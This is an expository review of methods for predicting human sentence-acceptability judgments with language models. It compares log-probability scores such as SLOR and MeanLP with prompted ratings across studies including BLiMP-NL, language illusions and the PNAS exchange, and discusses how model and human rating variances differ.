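Few collections of minimal pairs include a rating for each sentence. For *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian collection, 50 to 56 native speakers chose the better sentence in each pair. Such choices show which sentence people prefer, but not whether they find the other one slightly odd or completely unacceptable.

*BLiMP-NL* (Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,400 pairs of Dutch sentences covering 84 constructions. The researchers wrote ten pairs per construction by hand and produced the other 90 partly with ChatGPT. Native speakers rated nine pairs per construction, 756 in all, on a seven-point scale, and the researchers also recorded their word-by-word reading times. No rater saw both sentences of a pair, so nobody could mark one down just by comparing it with the other. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026),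 which reused the data, reports that the typical acceptable sentence had 20 ratings and the typical unacceptable one had 10. By its criterion, the ratings gave little support to the linguists' label in 38 of the 756 pairs.

*BLiMP-RO* reports that SLOR predicted the Dutch ratings best among the scores Suijkerbuijk and colleagues compared, and they recommend it for comparing models. Jang and colleagues, by contrast, found MeanLP sufficient for English translations, but word frequency probably varied less in their set than across 84 Dutch constructions.

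### Sentences on which models disagree

All the studies so far rely on a linguist to guess where a model might fail. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) uses models to find the test sentences. If two models rank a pair of sentences differently by probability, at least one must be wrong about which sentence people will choose.

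One study compared nine models, from a 2-gram model to GPT-2 and RoBERTa, using eight-word sentences. In each trial, people chose which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter in speech or writing. The question is about likelihood rather than naturalness, so it should suit language models well.

The test did not distinguish between the models on 90 random pairs of Reddit comments. Any two models agreed on 84.5 per cent of pairs on average, and no model was significantly better than another. None, including the 2-gram model, fell significantly below the noise ceiling, which is how well the majority choice of nine participants predicts the tenth's.

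Golan and colleagues then searched about 230,000 Reddit sentences for pairs on which two models disagreed strongly. All nine models except GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA now fell significantly below the ceiling. But GPT-2 still made clear mistakes. For example, it gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a higher log-probability (−32.3) than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" (−50.7), though all ten participants chose the sentence about rust. "Where is … when you need him" is a stock phrase, which makes it easy to predict.

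In a harder version, a program replaced words in real sentences to make two models' predictions diverge. GPT-2 gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a higher log-probability (−40.5) than "You can reach his stories on an instant" (−64.9), but all ten people again preferred the other sentence. The program also altered sentences so that a given model assigned them at least as high a probability as the originals. People systematically preferred the originals, whichever model the program had targeted.

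The search selects each model's errors, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a score is wrong on ordinary text. But they show that a model can do well on random sentences and still have serious faults.

Golan and colleagues had used raw log-probability, so they checked whether normalising would change their results. They trained a regression to predict people's choices from log-probability, MeanLP and PenLP together, and tested it on unseen pairs. Accuracy improved by 0.95 per cent on average, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. They suggest that normalising matters more when sentences differ greatly in length, as in the studies by Lau and colleagues. Their own sentences all had eight words. The check did not include SLOR, so it does not show how much a frequency correction would have helped.

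**BERT's score.** In 2020, Lau and colleagues scored sentences with BERT by hiding one token at a time. Golan and colleagues also compared this method with their own, which starts with every word hidden, reveals the words one by one in random order, and averages the log-probability over 100 orders.

| Sentence | Hiding one token at a time | Revealing words in random order | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
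| I found so many in things and called. | −55.1 | −55.9 | 30 |
| Khrushchev schizophrenic so far disproportionately goldfish fished alone. | −22.8 | −162.3 | 0 |

BERT splits long, rare words into several tokens, and each token is easy to guess from the others. The older method therefore gives higher scores to strings of long words. Dividing by the number of tokens would make this worse, because the second sentence has more tokens. The older method was slightly more accurate on random natural sentences, so the flaw probably had little effect on the results for Wikipedia translations. It could matter for text full of names or technical terms.

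### Sentences that fool people

People sometimes give high ratings to sentences that are ungrammatical or make no sense. These illusions are a hard test for a proxy, because a score that followed the grammar perfectly would disagree with the ratings.

**Comparative illusions.** "More students have been to Russia than I have" compares a number of students with nothing. In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, 494 people rated such sentences from 1 to 7. They rated that sentence as highly as the sensible "Many students have been to Russia more than I have". But they rated "More students have been to Russia than the teacher has" far below "More students have been to Russia than teachers have".

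The study's explanation is that people unconsciously correct the sentence to something a speaker probably meant. With s for the sentence heard and m for an intended sentence, Bayes' rule gives

P(m | s) = P(m) × P(s | m) / P(s)

A separate group of 199 people repaired the illusory sentences with as few edits as possible, most often to something like "Students have been to Russia more than I have". The study estimated P(m) and P(s) with GPT-2 Small, and P(s | m) from the number of edited words, with more edits giving a lower probability. It then averaged P(m | s) over the repairs of each sentence and tested whether this average predicted the ratings.

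SLOR served as a control in that test. It predicted the ratings of illusory sentences with a coefficient of 0.158 when all predictors were on a common scale. When the average over repairs was added to the regression, SLOR's coefficient fell to 0.103, while the average had a coefficient of 0.305. A sentence's acceptability thus depended more on how close it was to a probable good sentence than on its own normalised probability. The formula divides by the sentence's own probability, so for a given set of repairs, a less probable illusion should be easier to correct.

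A test of whether the score reproduces the illusion itself must also include sentences that people reject. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, ran such a test on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3. For example, they compared "More teenagers have used Tiktok than I have" with "Many teenagers have installed Tiktok more than I have", which people find odd because one installs an app only once. They used 32 sets of sentences for each of three illusions, and measured both perplexity, which ranks sentences in the reverse order of MeanLP, and surprisal, the negative log-probability of a single critical word.

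The second illusion was the depth-charge sentence, "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". People take it to mean that no head injury should be ignored, but it literally means the opposite. The third was the negative-polarity illusion, as in "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear". "Ever" needs a negative word in its own clause, but "no" is in the relative clause.

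| Illusion | Models that reproduced it by perplexity | Models that reproduced it by surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | BERT, RoBERTa | none |
| Depth-charge | none | RoBERTa, GPT-3 |
| Negative-polarity | none | all four |

The models told good sentences from bad ones in the controls in 21 of the 24 combinations of model, measure and illusion, but they lacked the human tendency to accept the illusory sentence. GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two left-to-right models, never showed an illusion when measured by perplexity, the measure closest to the proxy. All four models date from 2022 or earlier, so newer ones could behave differently.

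**Negative-polarity illusions.** Perplexity and surprisal plausibly disagree here because a whole-sentence score includes two opposing effects. An earlier "no" makes "ever" less surprising, but "no villager" is probably less expected than "the villager" in the control. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open. They also found that some models accepted "ever" after a misplaced "never" or "didn't", which does not fool people.

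Whether the whole-sentence score is wrong about this illusion depends on how fast people have to answer. People under time pressure accept sentences like the one about the hunter more readily than the same sentence without "no", but the effect disappears when they can take their time. Zhang and Gibson (2026), in *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions*, confirmed this in six untimed experiments with about 50 people each. People never rated the sentence that begins "The authors that no critics recommended have ever received" reliably above the same sentence with "the critics" in place of "no critics". Perplexity, which showed no illusion, matches the untimed judgements, and surprisal at "ever" matches the hurried ones. A sentence's log-probability doesn't change with the time people have to answer, so it cannot match both.

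Zhang and Gibson also found a version of the illusion that fools people without time pressure, which begins "Many authors that few critics recommended have ever received". They propose that readers of a complicated sentence lose track of which small word went where, and may remember this one as "Few authors that many critics recommended", which would make "ever" correct. Words with similar uses should be easier to swap, and the illusion appeared for the two most similar of the seven pairs they tested, "few" with "many" and "few" with "most". They did not test whether sentence log-probability reproduces it. A transformer has every earlier word of a short sentence available when it predicts "ever", so if it did accept this sentence, faulty memory for word positions would probably not be the reason.

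### Few sentences, and odd ones

Building sentences by hand lets an experimenter attribute a failure to a specific cause, but it produces few sentences. The 2023 study tests each illusion with 32 sets. Ratings are also expensive to collect. *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)* (2025), intended as a large public collection for English, began with 1,000 of about 15,000 planned sentences.

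Templates make it easy to generate thousands of sentences, but the sentences can be strange. *BLiMP* includes "Sam ran around some glaciers", and Zorro includes "the lie on the foot is flat". *BLiMP* treats this as harmless because both sentences of a pair are equally strange. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues doubt this, citing evidence that implausible content can affect which sentence of a pair people choose.

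The mix of constructions in these tests also doesn't reflect how often they occur in ordinary text. Islands and misplaced uses of "ever" make up a large part of the tests but are rare in newspapers and chatbot output. The score's average performance across the constructions in such a test is therefore a poor estimate of how well it would predict ratings of ordinary text. To measure that, an engineer would need acceptability ratings for a sample of that text.

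## Log-probability compared with asking the model

Researchers can ask the model for a numerical rating of how natural a sentence is, instead of computing a score from the sentence's probability. This method requires no linking function and no access to the model's probabilities. The two methods often disagree, even when used with the same model.

### The probability of a sentence and the probability of an answer

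Both methods use the probabilities that a model computes for the next token. A log-probability measures how likely the sentence itself is under the model. For a prompted judgment, the researcher gives the model a question that contains the sentence, and the judgment depends on the probabilities of the tokens that could begin the answer.

The model then usually picks an answer at random according to these probabilities, or picks the most likely one. Researchers who can see the probabilities can also calculate a graded score for a yes/no question:

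score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

The table shows this for two sentences from *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023). It uses invented probabilities for the model's answers when asked whether each sentence is good English.

| Sentence | P("Yes") | P("No") | Score | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every child has studied. | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.90 | Yes |
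| Every child have studied. | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.80 | Yes |

The model's most likely answer is wrong for the second, ungrammatical sentence, but the grammatical sentence still has the higher score. A model biased towards "Yes" can therefore judge single sentences wrongly and still rank them correctly.

Hu and Levy use another example to explain why the two methods can disagree. A researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the words and ask which word is most likely to come next. Both methods would give the same probabilities if the model reported its own predictions perfectly, but it may not, because asking tests both what the model has learned and whether it can report it.

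Answering a question about acceptability also requires the model to follow instructions. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) asked models to reply with A or B, but many early replies were neither, so it restricted the output to those two letters. The model must also understand the question. If asked whether a sentence is "natural", it could take the word to mean fluent, informal or common.

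A model can understand the question and still lose the relevant detail when it answers. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that models asked to explain their choice typically paraphrase or translate the sentences first, which often hides the grammatical feature at issue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, wrongly preferred "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" to "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes". The position of "only" decides whether "ever" is allowed, and a loose paraphrase can easily lose that detail.

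Rathkopf and Millière, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for when researchers overlook obstacles to a model's performance and conclude that it lacks an ability. But log-probability is also affected by factors other than acceptability, such as word frequency, sentence length and how common the message is. A well-phrased question could direct a model away from these factors, so neither method is better in principle.

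### The exchange in PNAS

The best-known dispute over the two methods took place in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested whether three OpenAI models can recognise ungrammatical sentences. They chose eight grammatical phenomena, including adjective order, comparative illusions and misplaced uses of "ever", with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They asked each model whether each of the 80 sentences was grammatically correct in English, ten times per sentence, which gave 2,400 answers.

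The models were two versions of GPT-3 (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has since replaced all of them, so their error rates do not apply to current models. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the other two because exactly half of the sentences were grammatical.

| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
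|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

The models differed much more in how often they answered "Yes" than in how well they distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. None was better than chance on the ungrammatical ones. Eighty native speakers, ten for each phenomenon, judged the same sentences by pressing one of two keys. They did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones.

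The models' answers were also unstable. Over ten repetitions of a sentence, a model gave its less frequent answer 1.84 times on average, out of a possible 5. People wavered less than the models on ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became more accurate and stable with repetition, while the models' answers did not. Part of the models' instability comes from random sampling, since a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 will answer "No" about twice in ten tries. Log-probability avoids this problem because it is the same each time for a given model and sentence.

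Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lack human-like language abilities. They considered the objection that the models might not have understood the question, but replied that models usually display a warning when they can't carry out a request, and none did. The absence of warnings is weak evidence that the models understood, since a model can misread a question and still answer it. They also argued that if critics can reject any test on which models do badly, nobody can refute the claim that models have human-like abilities.

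Hu, Mahowald, Levy and two colleagues answered in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024). For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a counterpart that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested. They checked whether the two GPT-3 models gave the grammatical sentence of each pair the higher probability. The models did so in all or nearly all pairs for every phenomenon except centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another. One of the ungrammatical examples begins "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired" and has no verb for the athlete. People also did badly on these sentences, judging 47.1 per cent of them correctly.

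The probabilities also predicted how many people accepted each sentence. Hu and colleagues took the surprisal (negative log-probability) of the sentence people saw and subtracted the surprisal of its counterpart. The correlation between this difference and the share of people who accepted the sentence was −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003, so people more often accepted sentences that were less surprising relative to their counterparts. This result supports using probability as a proxy for human judgments, but the method requires a matching sentence for every sentence tested.

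Hu and colleagues also questioned the labels. For example, 43 per cent of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had labelled ungrammatical. Participants also differed on whether to accept "themselves" for one person. Both look more like differences between speakers than lapses of attention.

Finally, they repeated the prompting experiment, giving the models the same instruction as the human participants. In the original experiment, people had been told to press C or N, but the models could answer in any form. With the matched instruction, only text-davinci-002 still had a bias towards "Yes". The two GPT-3 models remained close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the participants. The wording and the choice of model therefore explain much of the original failure. However, the sentences had been online, so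 some of them could have been in the newer models' training data.

Besides rejecting the pairwise comparison, Leivada and colleagues objected in their reply that fewer than half of the sentences in the new analysis came from the original study. They also objected to how Hu and colleagues had coded the models' answers, for example by counting "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct "C". They gave only this one example, so it's unclear from their reply how much the coding changed the results.

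Asking the model and using its probabilities were about equally poor ways to classify single sentences. For the two GPT-3 models, the best probability thresholds and the models' answers differed in accuracy by no more than three percentage points. The large gap in the exchange is therefore partly due to the difference between judging one sentence and comparing two.

### Early comparisons of the two methods

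Hu and Levy had made the same case for probabilities before the exchange. They tested six models that are now old: three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, up to 3 billion parameters, and three GPT-3 models. The models had to predict a sentence's last word, choose the more plausible of two words, judge single sentences and choose between two sentences. The last two tasks, on grammar, used 735 minimal pairs and three wordings of each question.

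Reading probabilities directly almost always gave the best results. The further a question was from simple next-word prediction, the less its answers correlated with the direct measurements. Every model that was better than chance gave better answers when shown both sentences of a pair than when asked about each one separately.

But their test of single sentences favoured the direct method, which only had to give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The prompted model had to answer "Yes" to the grammatical sentence and "No" to the other. In the invented example above, it would get half the answers right, although its scores rank the pair correctly.

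Hu and Levy suggest that the difference resembles the linguistic distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what they do in a particular situation. On this view, a model's sentence probabilities show its competence and its answers show its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction does not apply to language models, because extra time and resources do not help them recover from errors. Hu and Levy point out that models can correct some errors by writing out their reasoning first. That makes the distinction more plausible for models, but it does not show that sentence probabilities are the right measure of competence.

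Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, compared the methods on plausibility, which affects acceptability ratings but is not the same thing. They used sentence pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". They tested three 7-billion-parameter models, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. The table shows how often Mistral, the model that responded best to prompts, preferred the plausible sentence in such pairs.

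| Method | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Yes or no, after a definition of plausibility | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Chance is 0.50 in every row except the last, where it is 0.25 because the model had to answer correctly about both sentences. The same model could be more accurate than its log-probabilities when asked one question and no better than chance when asked another. The other two models, Falcon and MPT, were at chance with every question, but their log-probabilities were right in 71 to 79 per cent of these pairs, compared with 95 per cent for people.

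The rating question most resembles an acceptability rating, but it did poorly. This may be partly because a 7-point scale produces ties, which did not count as preferring the plausible sentence. Kauf and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities are more reliable than simple questions, though a question tailored to one model can do better. Instruction training also lowered the accuracy of Mistral's log-probabilities, so a model that answers questions better may give worse sentence probabilities.

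### Better ways of asking

Ide and colleagues tested whether careful questions could do better than the simple ones in these studies. They compared nine methods on two collections of minimal pairs, the English *BLiMP* and the Chinese *CLiMP*, using eight larger models in all. In one method, they calculated the yes/no score for each sentence of a pair and chose the higher-scoring sentence, which largely cancels a constant bias towards "Yes". In another, they put each sentence after a statement that the following sentence is grammatically acceptable, and compared the log-probabilities of the two complete texts.

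The table shows the percentage of English pairs that four of the models got right with some of these methods. Llama-3 has 70 billion parameters and Qwen2 has 57 billion.

| Method | Llama-3, base | Llama-3, instruct | Qwen2, base | Qwen2, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 79.6 | 77.1 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| MeanLP | 77.1 | 74.8 | 77.7 | 77.1 |
| Log-probability after the statement | 84.4 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 80.1 |
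| Choice between A and B | 77.4 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Yes/no score | 73.6 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 86.8 |

The yes/no score was best for five of the six models tested on English, and two of them did slightly better than individual people, who scored 88.6 per cent. On Chinese pairs, adding the statement was best for every model. Asking a model to choose between A and B did worse than the yes/no score in nearly every case, partly because some models tend to pick the same letter regardless of the sentences.

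Bayes' rule suggests why the added statement helps. With s for the sentence and c for the statement that it is acceptable, a model with perfectly consistent probabilities would satisfy

log P(s | c) = log P(s) + log P(c | s) − log P(c)

The last term is the same for both sentences of a pair, so adding the statement amounts to adding log P(c | s) to the sentence's own log-probability. This added term reflects how readily the model would call the sentence acceptable. Real models are not perfectly consistent, but the formula shows that this method combines the sentence's probability with something close to the model's answer to whether the sentence is acceptable.

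MeanLP did worse than raw log-probability for every model, by 2 to 3 percentage points in English and 9 to 11 in Chinese. The two sentences in a minimal pair already have nearly the same meaning, so dividing by length removes little unwanted variation and can reverse a correct ranking. For example, if the acceptable sentence has five tokens and a log-probability of −20, and the unacceptable one has six tokens and a log-probability of −22, raw log-probability favours the acceptable sentence, but MeanLP favours the unacceptable one (−3.7 against −4.0). MeanLP is more useful for unrelated sentences, whose lengths vary much more. Differences in length had almost no effect on the yes/no score.

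The yes/no score was better on subject–verb agreement, while adding the statement was better on quantifiers such as "all" and "every" and on sentences that leave out repeated words. A majority vote over both methods' predictions reached 90.2 per cent with the base version of Qwen2.

Both methods were less accurate when the two sentences in a pair contained the same words in a different order, as in "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Averaged over models and the two methods, accuracy was 71.6 per cent on these pairs and 87.9 per cent on the rest. Human accuracy was 83.1 and 89.7 per cent, respectively.

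### Can a model report its own probabilities?

If a model's answers were reports of its own sentence probabilities, prompting it for a rating would be another way to obtain the score. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using 670 minimal pairs from *BLiMP* and 378 from examples in *Linguistic Inquiry* (1,048 in total).

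They measured a model's direct preference by subtracting one sentence's log-probability from the other's. For the prompted preference they used eight questions, some of which asked the model to choose sentence 1 or sentence 2. For these, they asked each question twice with the sentences in opposite orders. With p₁ for the prompt that lists the sentence of interest first and p₂ for the prompt that lists it second, the preference for that sentence is

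½ [ log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂) ]

If a model favours the answer "1" by the same amount in both prompts, that amount raises the first difference and lowers the second, so it cancels out.

Both methods were well above chance, but they often disagreed about which sentence was better. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. If two methods were each right 85 per cent of the time and made unrelated errors, they would agree on 74.5 per cent of pairs, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise that to only about 81 per cent. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when researchers read their probabilities, and larger ones did better when asked.

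Low agreement does not rule out self-knowledge, since a model's answers could match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. But similar models have similar probabilities, so Song and colleagues also compared each model with close relatives, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting values. They used the 294 pairs on which models and methods disagreed enough to be informative. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-identical model.

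The answers therefore contain knowledge of grammar, but similar models seem to share that knowledge, and there is no sign that a model has special access to its own probabilities. Song and colleagues treat the probabilities as the true record of what a model knows, which is open to question because Wang and colleagues found grammatical information in models' internal activations that MeanLP missed. This objection does not affect the finding that a model's answers do not report its own probabilities.

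### What the score is a proxy of

These studies mostly involve choosing the better of two sentences, whereas the proxy has to predict graded ratings. Jang and colleagues make the most direct comparison for ratings, using their set of 300 original and machine-garbled sentences. They asked each model the same question people had answered, repeated it with ten random seeds, and averaged the ratings. The table shows Spearman correlations for sentences without images.

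| Model | Prompted rating and people | MeanLP and people | MeanLP and prompted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.89 | – | – |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3, 1 billion | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| llava-1.5, 7 billion | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

MeanLP does as well as prompting or better for the three models at the bottom of the table, but prompting gives higher correlations for the two strongest open models, by 0.16 for InternVL3-8B and 0.05 for Qwen2.5-7B. Those two are exceptions to Jang and colleagues' summary that MeanLP generally does at least as well as prompting for the open models. MeanLP is more consistent, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.79 across all five models, compared with 0.39 to 0.88 for prompted ratings. MeanLP is the safer choice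 for an untested small model, but prompting is worth trying if the model follows instructions well.

In the two families with more than one size, the larger model's ratings were much better, while MeanLP improved less or not at all. Prompting overtook log-probability at far fewer parameters than the 70 billion in the study by Song and colleagues. The tasks differ, though, and minimal pairs favour log-probability.

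The last column shows how well MeanLP predicts the same model's stated rating. For four of the five models, MeanLP correlates better with people's ratings than with the model's own, and for InternVL3-8B the two correlations are nearly equal. MeanLP is therefore a poor substitute for a model's stated rating. Unreliable answers may explain the low correlation for llava-1.5, but not the gap for models whose ratings match people's well.

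MeanLP is a better proxy for human ratings, but not an exact one. It measures how predictable a sentence is, and it correlates with human ratings because errors make sentences both less predictable and less acceptable. It can still contain information that the prompted rating lacks. The three correlations for Qwen2.5-7B imply that the best weighted combination of the two sets of ranks would correlate with human ratings at about 0.87, compared with 0.84 for the prompted rating alone. For InternVL3-8B, the gain would be less than 0.01.

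A prompted rating can also depend on a sentence's content. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, twelve models rated general statements such as "Ducks lay eggs". Their ratings depended on how common the property is and how well it distinguishes the kind, much as people's ratings do, but most strongly on whether the model judged the statement to be true. To get ratings of grammatical form alone, an experimenter would have to tell the model to ignore truth, as linguists do with people.

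Researchers often can't choose between the methods, because companies that sell access to closed models generally hide the probabilities of the input text. This is why GPT-4o has no MeanLP in the table. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped providing these probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper. When the probabilities are hidden, researchers can only use the prompted rating, and they can't check it against the model's own sentence probabilities.

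## How model ratings are distributed compared with human ratings

A model's prompted ratings can rank sentences almost exactly as people do and still be far too extreme or far too cautious. Jang and colleagues found both patterns when they plotted the ratings of the three models they considered most reliable. All three had high correlations with human ratings, but they used the four-point scale differently. GPT-4o's ratings gathered at the top and bottom, a pattern called polarisation. InternVL3-8B's clustered around 2 and 3. Qwen2.5-7B's looked most like people's, but with a much higher variance. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root.)

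These descriptions come from scatterplots that compare each sentence's rating in one condition with its rating in another, such as with and without an image. Jang and colleagues do not quantify the spread of the models' ratings, so it is unclear how much more Qwen's ratings varied. They describe the distribution of prompted ratings but not of MeanLP, so GPT-4o's polarised ratings are not evidence that log-probabilities are polarised.

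Qwen's ratings may resemble human ratings partly because of averaging. Each plotted rating is the average of ten runs with different random seeds, and Jang and colleagues suggest that Qwen may look human because its answers varied more between runs than the other models' did. A model that gives the same whole number in every run can only have averages of 1, 2, 3 or 4. A model that answers 2 in six runs and 3 in four has an average of 2.4, which looks like a finely graded judgment but may only reflect inconsistent answers.

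Human averages can similarly fall between the whole numbers because raters disagree. In the 2014 study by Lau and colleagues, one group of raters could only call a sentence natural or unnatural, recorded as 4 and 1. Their averages still covered the whole scale, much like those from the four-option version, because they disagreed about many sentences. An average of 2.5 can therefore mean either that everyone finds a sentence middling or that people are split on it. Disagreement doesn't explain all the intermediate averages, though, since raters given four options often chose the middle ones.

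### A perfect ranking with the wrong spread

The table shows invented ratings of six sentences, with a polarised model.

| Sentence | Average human rating | Model rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| D | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| E | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| F | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

The model ranks the sentences exactly as people do, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is about 0.92, and both sets of ratings average 2.5. But the standard deviation is 0.90 for people and 1.40 for the model, and the model's ratings are off by 0.6 on average, a fifth of the scale's range.

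The errors are largest in the middle. People rate C and D only 0.6 apart, but the model rates them 2.6 apart. An engineer who discards every sentence rated below 2 would lose A, B and C using the model's ratings, but only A and B using human ratings. With a cut-off of 3, D would pass on the model's rating, although people rate it 2.8.

### Between sentences, between raters, between runs

Ratings vary for several reasons, and a statement that a model's ratings vary more or less than people's can refer to any of these:

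| Variance | Calculated from | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Between sentences | the average rating of each sentence | how different the sentences seem |
| Between raters | different people's ratings of one sentence | differences in judgment and in use of the scale, and lapses of attention |
| Between runs | one model's repeated ratings of one sentence | random sampling of the model's answer |

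The standard deviations of 0.90 and 1.40 in the example measure variation between sentences. Published figures often combine this with variation between raters. For example, Jang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.05 for people's ratings of the machine-translated sentences, which seems to describe individual ratings rather than sentence averages. Comparing that figure with the spread of a model's averages would make the model's ratings look too narrowly spread, even if its averages matched people's perfectly.

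Separating the variances can even reverse a conclusion. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, compared how harmful models and people considered 1,580 associations. The average ratings for each association varied more for the models (standard deviation 0.76) than for people (0.59), even though the models avoided the upper end of the scale, which on its own suggests caution. This can happen if people disagree about each association more than the models do, because averaging opposed ratings gives a result nearer the middle.

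Running one model repeatedly is more like asking one person repeatedly than like asking different people. *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* compares how well human judgments repeat within one person and between people. Random errors affect both comparisons, but only the comparison between people includes differences in personal judgment and in how people use the scale.

How much of people's disagreement is lasting depends on the questions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) tests language models as stand-ins for survey participants, using answers that 2,057 people gave to 49 questions on two occasions. After removing differences between the questions' averages, about 61 per cent of the variance came from stable differences between people, mostly in how they answered particular questions. The share may differ for sentence acceptability ratings, but no number of repeated answers from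 one person would reproduce the stable differences between people.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini descriptions of survey respondents and asked it the same questions several times for each description. The variance between runs was 0.098, about an eighth of the 0.808 variance among real people that the descriptions left unexplained. The share of that unexplained variance that the runs reproduced ranged from 4.5 per cent for life satisfaction to 31.5 per cent for loyalty towards leaders. Averaging more runs gives a steadier estimate of the model's answer but does not recover the missing variation.

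Prompts and models are further sources of variation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on scoring language learners' writing, describes a design that can separate them. In its artificial data, three models score 120 texts with four versions of the instructions, five times each, for 7,200 scores in total. Researchers could use the same design for sentence ratings. If most of the variation came from the prompt's wording, running one prompt with ten seeds would give a precise estimate, but only for that somewhat arbitrary wording.

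### Spelling and the missing disagreement

*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025) provides the closest look at these variances on a language task. Nguyen and Rosseel wrote 70 pairs of short tweets that differed in the spelling of one word, such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". People used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer seemed, and they also guessed the writer's age. The study used 9,114 ratings from 217 people, about 22 for each tweet and question. Nguyen and Rosseel then asked 12 models the same questions, repeating each question as many times as people had answered it.

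They calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each tweet and averaged it over the tweets.

| Rater | Formality | Carefulness | Age, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.4 | 18.2 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

Squaring these figures gives variances, and GPT-5's variance between runs was only 3 to 15 per cent of the variance between people. If a model's uncertainty reflected human disagreement, its answers would also vary most for the tweets that people disagreed about most. But the correlation between the standard deviation of a model's answers and that of people's ratings was at most 0.30 for any model, and 0.24 for GPT-5.

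In the histograms, GPT-5's ratings of conventional and unconventional spellings were much further apart than people's. For carefulness, GPT-5 did exaggerate the difference, and its average rating dropped more than people's for all seven types of unconventional spelling. Replacing letters with a number, for example, lowered GPT-5's average by 62 points and people's by 34. For formality, GPT-5's average dropped less than people's for six of the seven types, but its two groups of ratings still overlapped less because the ratings within each group varied much less than people's. A histogram of individual ratings can therefore look polarised merely because the raters agree with each other.

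Nguyen and Rosseel also tested how well crude ratings correlate with people's. They simulated a rater that gave every unconventional spelling 0 or 1, at random, and every conventional one 99 or 100. Its Spearman correlation with people's average ratings was 0.717, compared with 0.845 for GPT-5. When they correlated the drop in rating within each pair instead, the correlation fell to −0.059 for the simulated rater and 0.524 for GPT-5. The first test mostly measures whether a rater can tell the two groups of spellings apart, much as a test on a set of original and machine-translated sentences does.

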